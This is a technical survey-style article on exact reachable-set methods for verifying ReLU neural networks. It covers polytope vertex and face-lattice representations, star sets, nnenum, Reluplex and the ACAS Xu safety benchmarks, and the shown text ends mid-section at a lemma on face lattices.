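# Exact reachable-set computation for ReLU networks using polytope vertex representations

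## ReLU networks, polytopes and reachable sets

Exact reachable-set computation checks a neural network by computing its reachable set, the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of inputs. The method suits networks built from the ReLU function, max(0, z), because such a network divides its inputs into flat-sided pieces and applies an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) to each piece. The reachable set is therefore a finite union of polytopes, which are bounded convex sets with flat sides, such as a triangle or a cube.

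Reachable sets are mainly used to verify safety. Tests on sampled inputs don't cover the inputs between them, which may be the ones that matter for an aircraft controller. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) introduced a family of exact methods that store each polytope's vertices and record which vertices lie on which faces.

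### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron computes its incoming value z by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adding a constant, its bias. It then outputs max(0, z). A neuron is active if z > 0 and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. A whole hidden layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the vector of the previous layer's outputs, W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of biases, and the ReLU is applied to each entry. The last layer usually has no ReLU.

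An activation pattern lists, for one input, which neurons are active. Fix a pattern and the network loses its only nonlinear ingredient, since every ReLU becomes either the identity or the constant zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write this with a diagonal matrix Dₖ for hidden layer k, which has a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. With two hidden layers the network becomes

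f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which is affine in x. The inputs that share a pattern also form a convex set, by induction over the layers. In the first layer the incoming values are affine functions of x, so "neuron i is active" is a linear inequality. Among the inputs that satisfy all the first-layer inequalities, the outputs of the first layer are affine in x. The incoming values of the second layer are therefore affine in x too, and its conditions are again linear inequalities. The argument repeats up to the last hidden layer.

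Their small example has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons, and no biases. The first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y) and h₃ = ReLU(−y). The second computes ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − h₃), ReLU(h₂) and ReLU(h₃), and the network outputs the first of these minus the second plus the third. Where x > 0 and y > x, only the first two neurons of each layer are active, so the output is (−x + y) − y = −x. Over the whole plane, the network equals max(−y, min(0, −x)).

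A neuron's activation boundary is the set of inputs where its incoming value is zero. For a first-layer neuron this is a hyperplane (a line, when there are two inputs), but deeper boundaries bend. In the example, the first neuron of the second layer has incoming value y − max(0, x). Its boundary is y = 0 for negative x and y = x for positive x, with the bend at x = 0, where a first-layer neuron changes state. Such a boundary is usually called a "bent hyperplane", and Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that it can cross itself or fall into separate parts. Within each region formed by the earlier layers, however, it is a flat piece of an ordinary hyperplane, so a program can work through a network neuron by neuron using only straight cuts. In one of the paper's illustrations, three first-layer neurons divide the plane into 7 regions, and one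 second-layer neuron splits 6 of them, giving 13 regions.

These pieces are usually called linear regions, but Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in the literature. Their example has seven activation patterns. Two of these occur only along half-lines, which leaves five regions with any area, and the network uses only three different affine functions on them (0, −x and −y). Methods that cut at every activation boundary produce one convex piece for each pattern that fills some area or volume, so they produce five pieces here. For these methods, each such piece is a linear region, so two neighbouring regions may have the same affine map. In the example, the output is −y on both sides of the line x = 0 when y is negative.

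### Why the reachable set is a union of polytopes

Let the input set be a polytope P, and let the network have n hidden neurons. For each activation pattern, take the piece of P where every active neuron has an incoming value of at least zero and every inactive neuron has an incoming value of at most zero. A neuron whose incoming value is exactly zero can count as either active or inactive, because max(0, z) is zero at z = 0 in both cases. Each non-empty piece is a polytope because it is bounded and defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Together, the pieces cover P.

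On each piece, the network acts as x ↦ Mx + c for some matrix M and vector c. An affine map sends a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images, so the image of a polytope is the convex hull of the images of its vertices, which is also a polytope. The reachable set is the union of these images. There are at most 2ⁿ of them, and usually far fewer, but their number still largely determines the amount of computation.

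When x and y in the example each range from −1 to 1, the upper left quarter of the square maps to the single value 0. The two triangles in the upper right quarter each map to the interval from −1 to 0, and the two lower quarters each map to the interval from 0 to 1. The reachable set is the union of these images, which is the interval from −1 to 1. As in the general case, image polytopes can overlap or coincide, and an image can have fewer dimensions than the piece it comes from. With several outputs, the union is generally not convex.

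### The safety question

Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, define a safety property as an input set and an unsafe output set. The network is safe on that property if no input in the set produces an output in the unsafe set. A few linear inequalities usually describe the unsafe set, which might, for example, contain all outputs where one particular score is the lowest.

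A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict given enough time and memory. Methods based on over-approximation enclose the reachable set in a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe. If it does contain unsafe outputs, the network may never produce any of them, so a single pass can't always determine whether the network is safe. Such a pass is therefore sound but not complete. Yang and colleagues add that the looseness of the over-approximation grows steeply with the size of the input set. Some verifiers therefore split the input set into smaller parts and try again.

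Other verifiers are complete but report only whether a property holds. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) is the standard early example. It extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLUs. Simplex is the classic procedure for linear programs, which are problems of maximising or minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Reluplex searches for one input that violates the property and either finds one or establishes that none exists. A single violating input does not show whether the violations cover a tiny part of the input set or half of it.

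If each output polytope in an exact reachable set keeps its link to the piece of the input set it came from, one can recover the whole unsafe input region, meaning all inputs in the given set whose outputs violate the property. The reachable set also shows how close the safe outputs come to the unsafe ones, and it can be reused to check a second property on the same input set. However, the method computes the whole reachable set even when one counterexample would have been enough.

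No complete method is likely to be fast on every network, because the yes-or-no question is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by building logical formulas out of ReLUs. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. This expression computes a clause of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic.

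"Exact" also describes the algorithm rather than the arithmetic. The Reluplex experiments used double-precision floating point, and its developers state that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. The same caveat applies to any exact method run in floating point.

### Two descriptions of a polytope

The half-space representation of a polytope is a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b. The vertex representation is a list of corner points v₁, …, vₖ. The polytope is the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all weighted averages λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ with non-negative weights that add up to 1. *Basic Properties of Convex Polytopes* (Henk, Richter-Gebert and Ziegler, 2017) states as the main theorem of the subject that every polytope has both representations.

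The square with x and y between −1 and 1 can be described by four inequalities or by its four vertices, (±1, ±1). In d dimensions, a box has 2d inequalities and 2ᵈ vertices, which means 10 inequalities and 32 vertices when d = 5, and 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 vertices when d = 20. Conversely, the cross-polytope, which in three dimensions is the octahedron, has 2ᵈ inequalities and only 2d vertices.

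Whether it is better to describe a polytope by inequalities or by vertices depends on the operation. Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026) explain in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* that intersecting two polytopes or testing whether a point belongs to one is straightforward with inequalities, while projections and images under linear maps are immediate with vertices. A ReLU layer requires both multiplying by the weights, which is easy with vertices, and cutting at an activation boundary, which is easy with inequalities because it adds just one more inequality. A program that always uses the more convenient description therefore has to convert back and forth at each layer.

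Converting inequalities to vertices takes a lot of computation, partly because a polytope with m inequalities in d dimensions can have on the order of m to the power ⌊d/2⌋ vertices. Conversion is also hard relative to the size of the output. Kaibel and Pfetsch's *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory* lists as open whether any algorithm can find the vertices of a general polytope in time polynomial in the input and output sizes. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for any fixed dimension, but the exponent grows with the dimension.

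The two leading methods for converting inequalities to vertices are double description and reverse search. The double description method adds the inequalities one at a time and updates the vertex list after each, but the intermediate polytopes can have exponentially more vertices than the final one. Reverse search follows the paths of the simplex algorithm backwards. It takes time proportional to the number of vertices, up to a polynomial factor, but only when each vertex corresponds to exactly one simplex basis. In October 2026, Allamigeon and colleagues still described conversion as one of the main bottlenecks in applications that include neural network verification.

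### Why the vertices are enough to bound a neuron

The vertex representation is attractive despite its size because a linear function on a polytope, with or without an added constant, takes its maximum and minimum at vertices.

To prove this, let g(x) = c·x + e, and let x be any point of a polytope with vertices v₁, …, vₖ. Then x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Because g is affine, g(x) = λ₁g(v₁) + … + λₖg(vₖ). This is a weighted average of the vertex values, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them, and g attains both at vertices.

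Within a region where the earlier layers are affine, a neuron's incoming value is also affine. For example, on the square from before, the incoming value 2x − y + 0.5 equals −0.5, 3.5, 1.5 and −2.5 at the corners (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). It therefore ranges from −2.5 to 3.5, and the activation boundary passes through the square. If the bias were 4, the corner values would be 3, 7, 5 and 1, so the neuron would be active everywhere on the square and no cut would be needed. Computing the same two bounds from the inequalities alone would generally take two linear programs, one to minimise and one to maximise.

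### Faces, the face lattice and the incidence matrix

When a hyperplane cuts a polytope, new vertices appear where it crosses the edges. A program computing the cut therefore has to know which pairs of vertices the edges connect, and a list of vertex coordinates does not include this.

A face of a polytope is the intersection of the polytope with a hyperplane that has the whole polytope on one side. Equivalently, it is the set of points in the polytope where some linear function reaches its maximum. A vertex is a face of dimension 0, an edge is a face of dimension 1, and a facet is a face one dimension below the polytope. A square's facets are its four edges, while a cube has six square facets and twelve edges. By convention, the empty set and the whole polytope are also faces.

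The face lattice is the list of all faces, with the record of which contains which. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a tetrahedron. If the corners are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each face goes by the corners it contains, the lattice is:

| Dimension | Faces |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1234 (the solid) |
| 2 | 123, 124, 134, 234 |
| 1 | 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (empty set) | ∅ |

There are 14 faces, not counting the solid itself and the empty set. The labels show whether one face contains another. For example, edge 23 lies in facets 123 and 234 and contains vertices 2 and 3.

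The facet-vertex incidence matrix keeps only the top and bottom of this structure. It has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where the facet contains the vertex and a 0 elsewhere:

| Facet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 124 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 134 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 234 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Henk and colleagues give a rule for recovering all the faces of a polytope from the lists of vertices in each facet. A set of vertices is the vertex set of a face exactly when no other vertex lies in all the facets that contain the set. For example, corners 1 and 2 of a tetrahedron share the facets 123 and 124, and no other corner lies in both, so 12 is a face, in this case an edge. In a polytope of dimension d ≤ 4, two vertices share an edge if and only if at least d − 1 facets contain them both. This simpler test can fail from dimension five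 on.

Kaibel and Pfetsch's *Computing the Face Lattice of a Polytope from its Vertex-Facet Incidences* gives an algorithm that rebuilds the whole lattice from the matrix. Its running time is proportional to the product of the number of faces, the number of ones in the matrix, and the smaller of the numbers of vertices and facets. The matrix is usually more compact than the lattice. A five-dimensional box has 243 non-empty faces and 810 containments between faces of neighbouring dimensions, while its matrix has 10 rows and 32 columns.

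The affine map in a network layer preserves every containment in both records unless it flattens the polytope, so only the vertex coordinates need updating. Gaines and Bi proved that the linear regions of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d facets on average, the same number as a d-dimensional box, whatever the depth and width. The theorem holds for all weights except a negligible set of degenerate cases, but it averages over regions of the entire input space and does not bound the number of vertices.

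### The ACAS Xu networks

Most tests of exact methods use the ACAS Xu family of networks. ACAS Xu is an airborne collision avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft, called the ownship, how to turn when an intruder comes near. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is hard to fit on certified avionics hardware. An array of 45 small networks can replace the table and needs less than 3 megabytes in total.

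Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons (300 in all) and five outputs. The inputs are the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ (both in radians, relative to the ownship's heading), and the speeds v_own and v_int of the ownship and intruder in feet per second. The outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the advisory with the lowest score is the best action.

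Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of two further quantities, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine fixed values from 0 to 100 seconds). N₂,₃ is the network for the second advisory value (weak left) and the third time value (5 seconds).

Katz and colleagues defined ten safety properties for these networks, and the first four have become the usual test set. The table lists the outputs that would violate each property. An input without a stated bound can take any value in its full range.

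| Property | Input set | Unsafe outputs | Intended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | Clear-of-conflict score above 1500 | All 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear-of-conflict score is the highest | The 36 whose previous advisory was a turn |
| 3 | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | Clear-of-conflict score is the lowest | All but N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ |
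| 4 | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | Clear-of-conflict score is the lowest | All but N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ |

Properties 1 and 2 concern a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. In properties 3 and 4, the intruder is close and directly ahead. It is approaching the ownship in property 3 and moving away more slowly than the ownship in property 4. The input sets of properties 1 to 3 are five-dimensional boxes with 32 vertices. Property 4 fixes ψ, so its box has four dimensions and 16 vertices.

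Counts of "unsafe" networks should be read alongside the last column, because some include networks that the original property definitions exclude. Yang and colleagues tested all four properties on all 45 networks, and only N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ violated properties 3 and 4. These are the three networks that the original definitions of those properties exclude. They cover cases where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost, so clear of conflict may well be the right advice. Violations of property 2 are common even among the networks it was intended for. Katz and colleagues report that these violations were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

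## 2017 to 2020: exact reachable sets from inequalities and linear programs

Before the vertex methods, members of the same Vanderbilt University group computed exact reachable sets from inequalities. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) gives a layer-by-layer procedure. Each ReLU layer takes a list of polytopes and usually returns a longer one.

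### Testing every activation pattern

Suppose the polytope Ax ≤ e enters a layer of n neurons with weights W and biases b. The procedure tries all 2ⁿ activation patterns of the layer. As before, let D be the diagonal matrix for the pattern, and let I be the identity matrix. The part of the polytope with that pattern contains the points that satisfy

Ax ≤ e, (I − D)(Wx + b) ≤ 0 and D(Wx + b) ≥ 0.

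A linear program checks whether any such point exists. If none does, the procedure drops the pattern. Otherwise, it applies the map x ↦ D(Wx + b) to this part and passes the image to the next layer. (The paper's final formula for patterns with both active and inactive neurons omits the factor D, although the derivation includes it.) After the last layer, the same kind of test checks whether any output polytope intersects the unsafe set.

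Xiang and colleagues tried this on a network with random weights, three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven neurons and two outputs. For inputs between −1 and 1, the reachable set consisted of 1,250 polytopes. Computing it took 1,238 seconds on a personal computer, or 705 seconds with four cores working in parallel. The theoretical maximum is 2⁴⁹ polytopes, about 560 trillion, so nearly all patterns were empty. The procedure as written still has to test 128 patterns for each polytope in each layer. For a 50-neuron layer of an ACAS Xu network, it would have to test more than 10¹⁵ patterns per polytope.

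Applying the map itself also takes a lot of computation. Setting an inactive neuron's output to zero flattens the polytope, and the flattened shape can have boundaries that match none of the original inequalities. For example, setting y to zero in the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 gives the interval −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, but x ≤ 1 is not one of the diamond's four inequalities. It has to be derived by adding two of them, x + y ≤ 1 and x − y ≤ 1. The same step is easy with vertices, because the four corners simply move to −1, 0, 0 and 1. The 2017 method therefore converts each polytope to vertices and back in every layer. Yang and colleagues attribute the method's slowness to these conversions and the feasibility tests.

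### Cutting one neuron at a time

*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) replaced the loop over patterns with a loop over neurons. Its basic operation, stepReLU, cuts a polytope at one neuron's activation boundary, leaves the active part unchanged, and sets that neuron's coordinate to zero on the inactive part. The algorithm then processes the resulting polytopes at the next neuron. Before any cutting, it uses linear programs to find the range of each incoming value, so it can skip neurons that are active on the whole polytope.

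The paper has a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range from 0 to 2. The three hidden neurons have the incoming values

z₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 1 and z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5.

Their ranges are 0.5 to 4.5, −3 to 1, and −0.5 to 3.5, so neuron 1 is always active and the other two need cuts. The boundary of neuron 2 cuts off a triangle with corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), where the neuron is active. The boundary of neuron 3 cuts off the corner of the square near the origin.

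This makes three linear regions, but the paper reports only two polytopes for the hidden layer because a rule deletes the flattened part of a cut if it lies inside the other part. Near the origin, neurons 2 and 3 are both inactive and the layer's output is (2x₁ + 0.5, 0, 0). These outputs form a line segment that is already an edge of the neighbouring region's image. Deleting the segment leaves the reachable set exact but removes the link to the inputs near the origin, which a program would need to recover every unsafe input.

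Polytopes entering a layer don't affect each other, so they can be divided among several processors. On a 250-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits, using four cores cut the time from 685 to 223 seconds. Tran and colleagues also verified six ACAS Xu cases on a four-core computer. The quickest took 249 seconds and produced 16 output polytopes, while the slowest took 4,638 seconds and produced 345. All six cases took roughly 10 to 16 seconds per output polytope. The last two layers usually took more than half the time, because they receive the most polytopes and each polytope has gained inequalities from earlier cuts. The program still relied on the general polytope toolbox used in 2017 and computed affine maps of polytopes stored as inequalities.

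### Star sets

Later that year, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the conversions by storing polytopes differently. A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are basis vectors, and linear constraints on a vector of coefficients α. It represents the set

{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}.

An affine map x ↦ Wx + b replaces c with Wc + b and V with WV, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Setting neuron i's output to zero replaces entry i of c and row i of V with zeros. Intersecting the set with a half-space h·x ≤ g adds one constraint, (hV)α ≤ g − h·c. These operations use only matrix arithmetic and don't require finding vertices or facets.

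In the example, the input square has c = 0 and V = I, so α is the input, with both coefficients between 0 and 2. After the affine map, c is (0.5, −1, −0.5) and the rows of V are (2, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). The cut at neuron 2 adds α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1 to the active part and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 1 to the inactive part. The set lies in three dimensions, but its constraints still describe a two-dimensional polygon. In an ACAS Xu network, the hidden layers have 50 dimensions, but the constraints never involve more than five coefficients.

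Because α remains the input throughout, each output star's constraints also describe the piece of the input set it came from. Adding the unsafe conditions to those constraints gives the unsafe inputs in that piece. For a modified version of property 3 on N₂,₈, 60 of the 421 output stars reached the unsafe set, and Tran and colleagues built the complete set of violating inputs from them in about one second.

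A star does not directly show the sign of a neuron's incoming value. Let cᵢ be entry i of the centre and Vᵢ row i of V, after the affine map. The bounds on the incoming value zᵢ are the solutions of two linear programs:

lᵢ = minimum of cᵢ + Vᵢα, subject to Cα ≤ d

uᵢ = maximum of cᵢ + Vᵢα, subject to Cα ≤ d

If lᵢ ≥ 0, the neuron is active on the whole set, and if uᵢ ≤ 0, it is inactive. Otherwise the set must be cut. Computing both bounds for a layer of 50 neurons can require 100 linear programs for every star that enters it, and each cut adds one constraint to the later programs.

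Tran and colleagues compared the star method with the earlier polytope method on 17 ACAS Xu cases, running both on 90 cores. The polytope method finished ten of the cases within an hour, and on those ten the star method was 36 to 80 times faster. The star method was also about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average, but Reluplex used only one core. When the star method also used one core, for property 3 on N₂,₈, it took 790 seconds and Reluplex took 653. Much of the average speedup over Reluplex therefore comes from parallel computing.

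Star sets became the core of the Neural Network Verification tool, which *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes as a collection of reachability algorithms for several set representations. The tool can also over-approximate by keeping one star per layer instead of cutting. It is still in use, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists a third version, which uses star sets and can construct all counterexample inputs in its exact mode.

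### Avoiding most of the linear programs

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, kept the star set but looked for faster ways to find the signs of neuron inputs. Their tool, nnenum, stores a sample point with each star and applies every affine map to both. If a neuron's input is positive at the sample point, its maximum over the star must be positive, so nnenum needs only one linear program, for the minimum, instead of two.

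The tool can often avoid the remaining linear program by using a zonotope, the image of a box under an affine map. It applies the star's affine maps to the input box and ignores the cuts, so the zonotope always contains the star. Computing the zonotope's bounds on a neuron takes only a sum. In the example, the box has centre (1, 1) and extends 1 in each direction, so z₁ is 2.5 at the centre and can vary by |2| + |0| = 2 either way. Since z₁ stays between 0.5 and 4.5, neuron 1 is active, and the tool doesn't need a linear program to prove it.

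But ignoring the cuts makes the zonotope too large. On the triangle where neuron 2 is active, z₃ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, whereas the original box gives −0.5 to 3.5. Bak and colleagues therefore shrink the box after each cut. The condition x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 limits x₁ to between 1 and 2 and x₂ to between 0 and 1. On this smaller box, the bounds for z₃ are 0.5 and 2.5, so z₃ must be positive. The tool uses only the newest cut to shrink the box, because finding the tightest box for all the cuts together would take more linear programs.

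It also helps to compute the signs for a whole layer before cutting. If a neuron is active throughout a set, it is active on both pieces after a cut, so the program needn't check it again.

Bak and colleagues measured these changes one after another. The table gives times in seconds for two safe ACAS Xu cases. Each row adds a change to the row above, except the second, which replaces the test in the first.

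| Version | Property 1, N₁,₁ | Property 3, N₁,₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the star and test each sign for feasibility | Over 600 | 533 |
| Minimise and maximise each incoming value | 399 | 233 |
| Store a sample point | 166 | 116 |
| Check a zonotope first | 159 | 65 |
| Find the signs for a whole layer at once | 129 | 50 |
| Shrink the zonotope's box after cuts | 50 | 43 |
| Use 12 parallel threads | 10 | 9 |

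The zonotope hardly helped on property 1 until the tool began to shrink its box. That property has a much larger input set, so an outer bound that ignores the cuts is likely to be loose.

With all the changes, nnenum verified properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. On property 9, nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took 12,576 seconds. Both tools went through the same 338,600 combinations of neuron states, so nnenum was faster because it did less work per set. The two tools also differ in programming language and search order, so the ratio of their times doesn't isolate the effect of solving fewer linear programs.

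On unsafe networks, the tool's running time can be shorter than the time needed to compute the full reachable set, because the tool follows one set to the output before returning to the others and stops at the first violation. On property 2 for N₂,₂, it finished in 0.7 seconds this way, while a version that advanced all sets together timed out after ten minutes.

### Searching for one violation

Reluplex and its successor Marabou always stop at the first violation because they are built to determine only whether one exists. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable. It then fixes these mismatches one at a time.

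The paper's example is a network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The algorithm checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output up to 0.5. That neuron's incoming value is still zero, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5, then sets x to 0.5 and the second neuron's incoming value to −0.5 to match. Every condition now holds, so the algorithm has found a valid input, x = 0.5, without having to decide in advance whether a neuron was active.

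Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other variables, and its developers found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. Even so, proving property 1 for 41 networks took about 1.5 million splits and 394,517 seconds in total.

Marabou is faster and can divide the input set among parallel workers. Both tools can prove a property without visiting every linear region, which is an advantage when the outputs are far from unsafe. In the tests by Bak and colleagues, Marabou proved property 1 for N₁,₉ in 43 seconds, while NNV failed to finish in ten minutes. (Later branch-and-bound verifiers also search for a verdict and do not build the reachable set.)

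### What a vertex method trades

According to Yang and colleagues, star sets avoid the conversions of the 2017 method but need too many optimisations when a network has many neurons. A vertex method replaces each optimisation by evaluating the neuron's input at every vertex. In the example, the triangle's corners (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) give z₃ the values 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so neuron 3 is active throughout the triangle. The bounds 0.5 and 2.5 are exact, and vertex bounds remain so after any number of cuts, whereas a zonotope's bounds may not be exact.

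In exchange, the program has to store every vertex and compute new ones at each split. Bounding a neuron takes one evaluation per vertex. For a box, each added input doubles the number of vertices, and so the work, but adds only one variable and two inequalities to each linear program.

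## 2020: deciding ReLU signs from vertices and splitting polytopes

Yang and colleagues' 2020 method stores each polytope's vertices together with its face lattice. A layer's affine map changes only the vertex coordinates. At each ReLU, the program checks whether the activation boundary passes through the polytope and, if it does, splits the polytope along that boundary.

### The vertex sign test

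Suppose a polytope S with vertices v₁, …, vₖ enters a layer, and one neuron of that layer has the incoming value z(v) = w·v + b. The program computes z at every vertex and labels the vertex positive, negative or zero. There are then three cases:

- No vertex is negative. The neuron's output equals its incoming value on all of S, so that coordinate stays as it is.
- No vertex is positive. The output is zero on all of S, so the program sets the neuron's coordinate to zero at every vertex.
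- Some vertices are positive and others are negative. The boundary passes through S, and the program splits it.

If every vertex is zero, the first two cases both apply and give the same result.

The test needs no linear program because an affine function on a polytope takes its minimum and maximum at vertices. If z is positive at one vertex of S and negative at another, splitting S gives two nonempty pieces with the same dimension as S. This is because z stays positive near the positive vertex, so the active piece contains all of S close to that vertex, and the same argument applies to the inactive piece. The 2017 method had to check each candidate piece for feasibility.

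One matrix product gives the value of every neuron in a layer at every vertex. For a 32-vertex polytope passing between two 50-neuron layers, this takes 50 × 50 × 32 = 80,000 multiplications.

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use the same principle to prove that control systems are stable. Part of their proof requires a network's output to be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and they check this at the vertices of every linear region. They state that evaluating a batch of vertices is generally faster than solving a set of linear programs. They also show that the check takes only polynomial time given the vertices of all the regions. Without the vertices it is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. So a vertex method doesn't remove the difficulty of verification, because the sign test is fast only after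 the program has computed the vertices.

### When an affine map flattens the polytope

A layer can map a polytope into fewer dimensions. For example, the map (x₁, x₂) ↦ x₁ + x₂ sends the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1 to the interval from −2 to 2. The corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both map to 0, in the middle of the interval. The program still records four vertices and four edges, although an interval has only two vertices. Henk and colleagues call two polytopes affinely equivalent only if an affine map matches their points one to one. If the map merges points, as here, the image can have a different face lattice from the original.

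The sign test is still valid, because it only requires S to be the convex hull of the listed points, so that every point of S is a weighted average of them. An extra point inside S can't be lower than the true minimum or higher than the true maximum.

Splitting needs a stronger argument, because it also uses the edges. Let R be the piece of the input set that produces S, and let x ↦ Mx + c be the affine map from R to S. In terms of the input, the neuron's incoming value is

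z(x) = w·(Mx + c) + b,

which is an affine function on R. Yang and colleagues therefore test the boundary on R. The stored lattice is the lattice of R, and the listed vertices of S are the images of the true corners of R, so it doesn't matter whether they are also corners of S. In effect, the program always cuts up the input set, and the coordinates in the current layer only determine where to cut. The stored link between R and S later allows the program to trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs.

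*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) restates the algorithm and makes the same choice explicitly. When a layer lowers the dimension, the algorithm keeps the whole lattice, including faces with more dimensions than the new space, to preserve all geometric information from earlier layers.

### Finding the new vertices

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z is positive at some vertices of R and negative at others. Its activation boundary H is the hyperplane z = 0 in the coordinates of R. H splits R into two polytopes that share the cut R ∩ H. Each polytope's vertices are the vertices of R on its side of H, plus the vertices of the cut.

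Every vertex of the cut is either a vertex of R with z = 0 or a point where H crosses an edge of R. To see why, take any vertex u of the cut and let F be the smallest face of R that contains it, so that u lies in the interior of F. If F had two or more dimensions, H would contain a short line segment that passes through u and stays inside F. Then u would lie in the middle of a segment in the cut and could not be a vertex, so F must be a vertex or an edge. If F is an edge, it can't lie within H, for the same reason, so z has opposite signs at its two ends.

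The program can thus find the new vertices by looking through the list of edges for those with one positive and one negative end. Let p be the positive end and q the negative end, with incoming values z_p > 0 and z_q < 0. The points of the edge are p + t(q − p), for t between 0 and 1. Because z is affine, its value at such a point is

z_p + t(z_q − z_p).

Setting this to zero gives

t = z_p / (z_p − z_q).

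The denominator is the sum of the positive numbers z_p and −z_q, so t lies strictly between 0 and 1. If z is 1 at p and −3 at q, then t = 1/4, and the new vertex is a quarter of the way from p to q.

The same t applies in the input space and in the coordinates of the current layer, because an affine map preserves ratios along a line. The program can therefore use t to compute both the new input point and its image, without inverting a matrix.

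The 2020 paper does not give this formula. Baharlouei, Brevis and colleagues give it in the equivalent form t = −(w·p + b)/(w·(q − p)) in *Exact Integration of ReLU-type Neural Networks for Solving PDEs* (2026). They use it to train networks with one hidden layer to solve partial differential equations, which requires exact integrals over the region where each neuron is active. Because t changes smoothly with the weights almost everywhere, they can also differentiate the positions of the new vertices during training.

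Baharlouei and colleagues work in two dimensions, where edges are easy to find because each consecutive pair of vertices around a polygon's outline forms one. They go through the edges in order with the Sutherland–Hodgman algorithm, a classic method for clipping polygons. For each edge, the algorithm compares the signs of the neuron's input at the two ends. If they differ, it adds the interpolated point where the input is zero to the output. It then adds the far end of the edge if the neuron is active there. The output is again a polygon with ordered vertices, so the same procedure works for the next neuron.

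In three or more dimensions, the vertices have no such order. A cube's eight vertices form 28 pairs, of which only 12 are edges. Interpolating between the ends of a diagonal would give a point in the cut, but not one of its corners. The program therefore takes the edges from the face lattice, which it has to update after every split before processing the next neuron.

### Climbing the face lattice

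Updating the edges requires information about larger faces, because H creates a new edge when it cuts through a two-dimensional face and a new two-dimensional face when it cuts through a three-dimensional one. Yang and colleagues use one procedure for all dimensions, justified by two lemmas. It starts from the edges that H crosses, moves up the lattice to the larger faces that contain them, and creates one new face from each of these faces.

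Lemma 1. If H meets a k-dimensional face F, it also meets every (k+1)-dimensional face G that contains F.

Proof. Some point lies in both F and H. Since F is part of G, the same point lies in both G and H.

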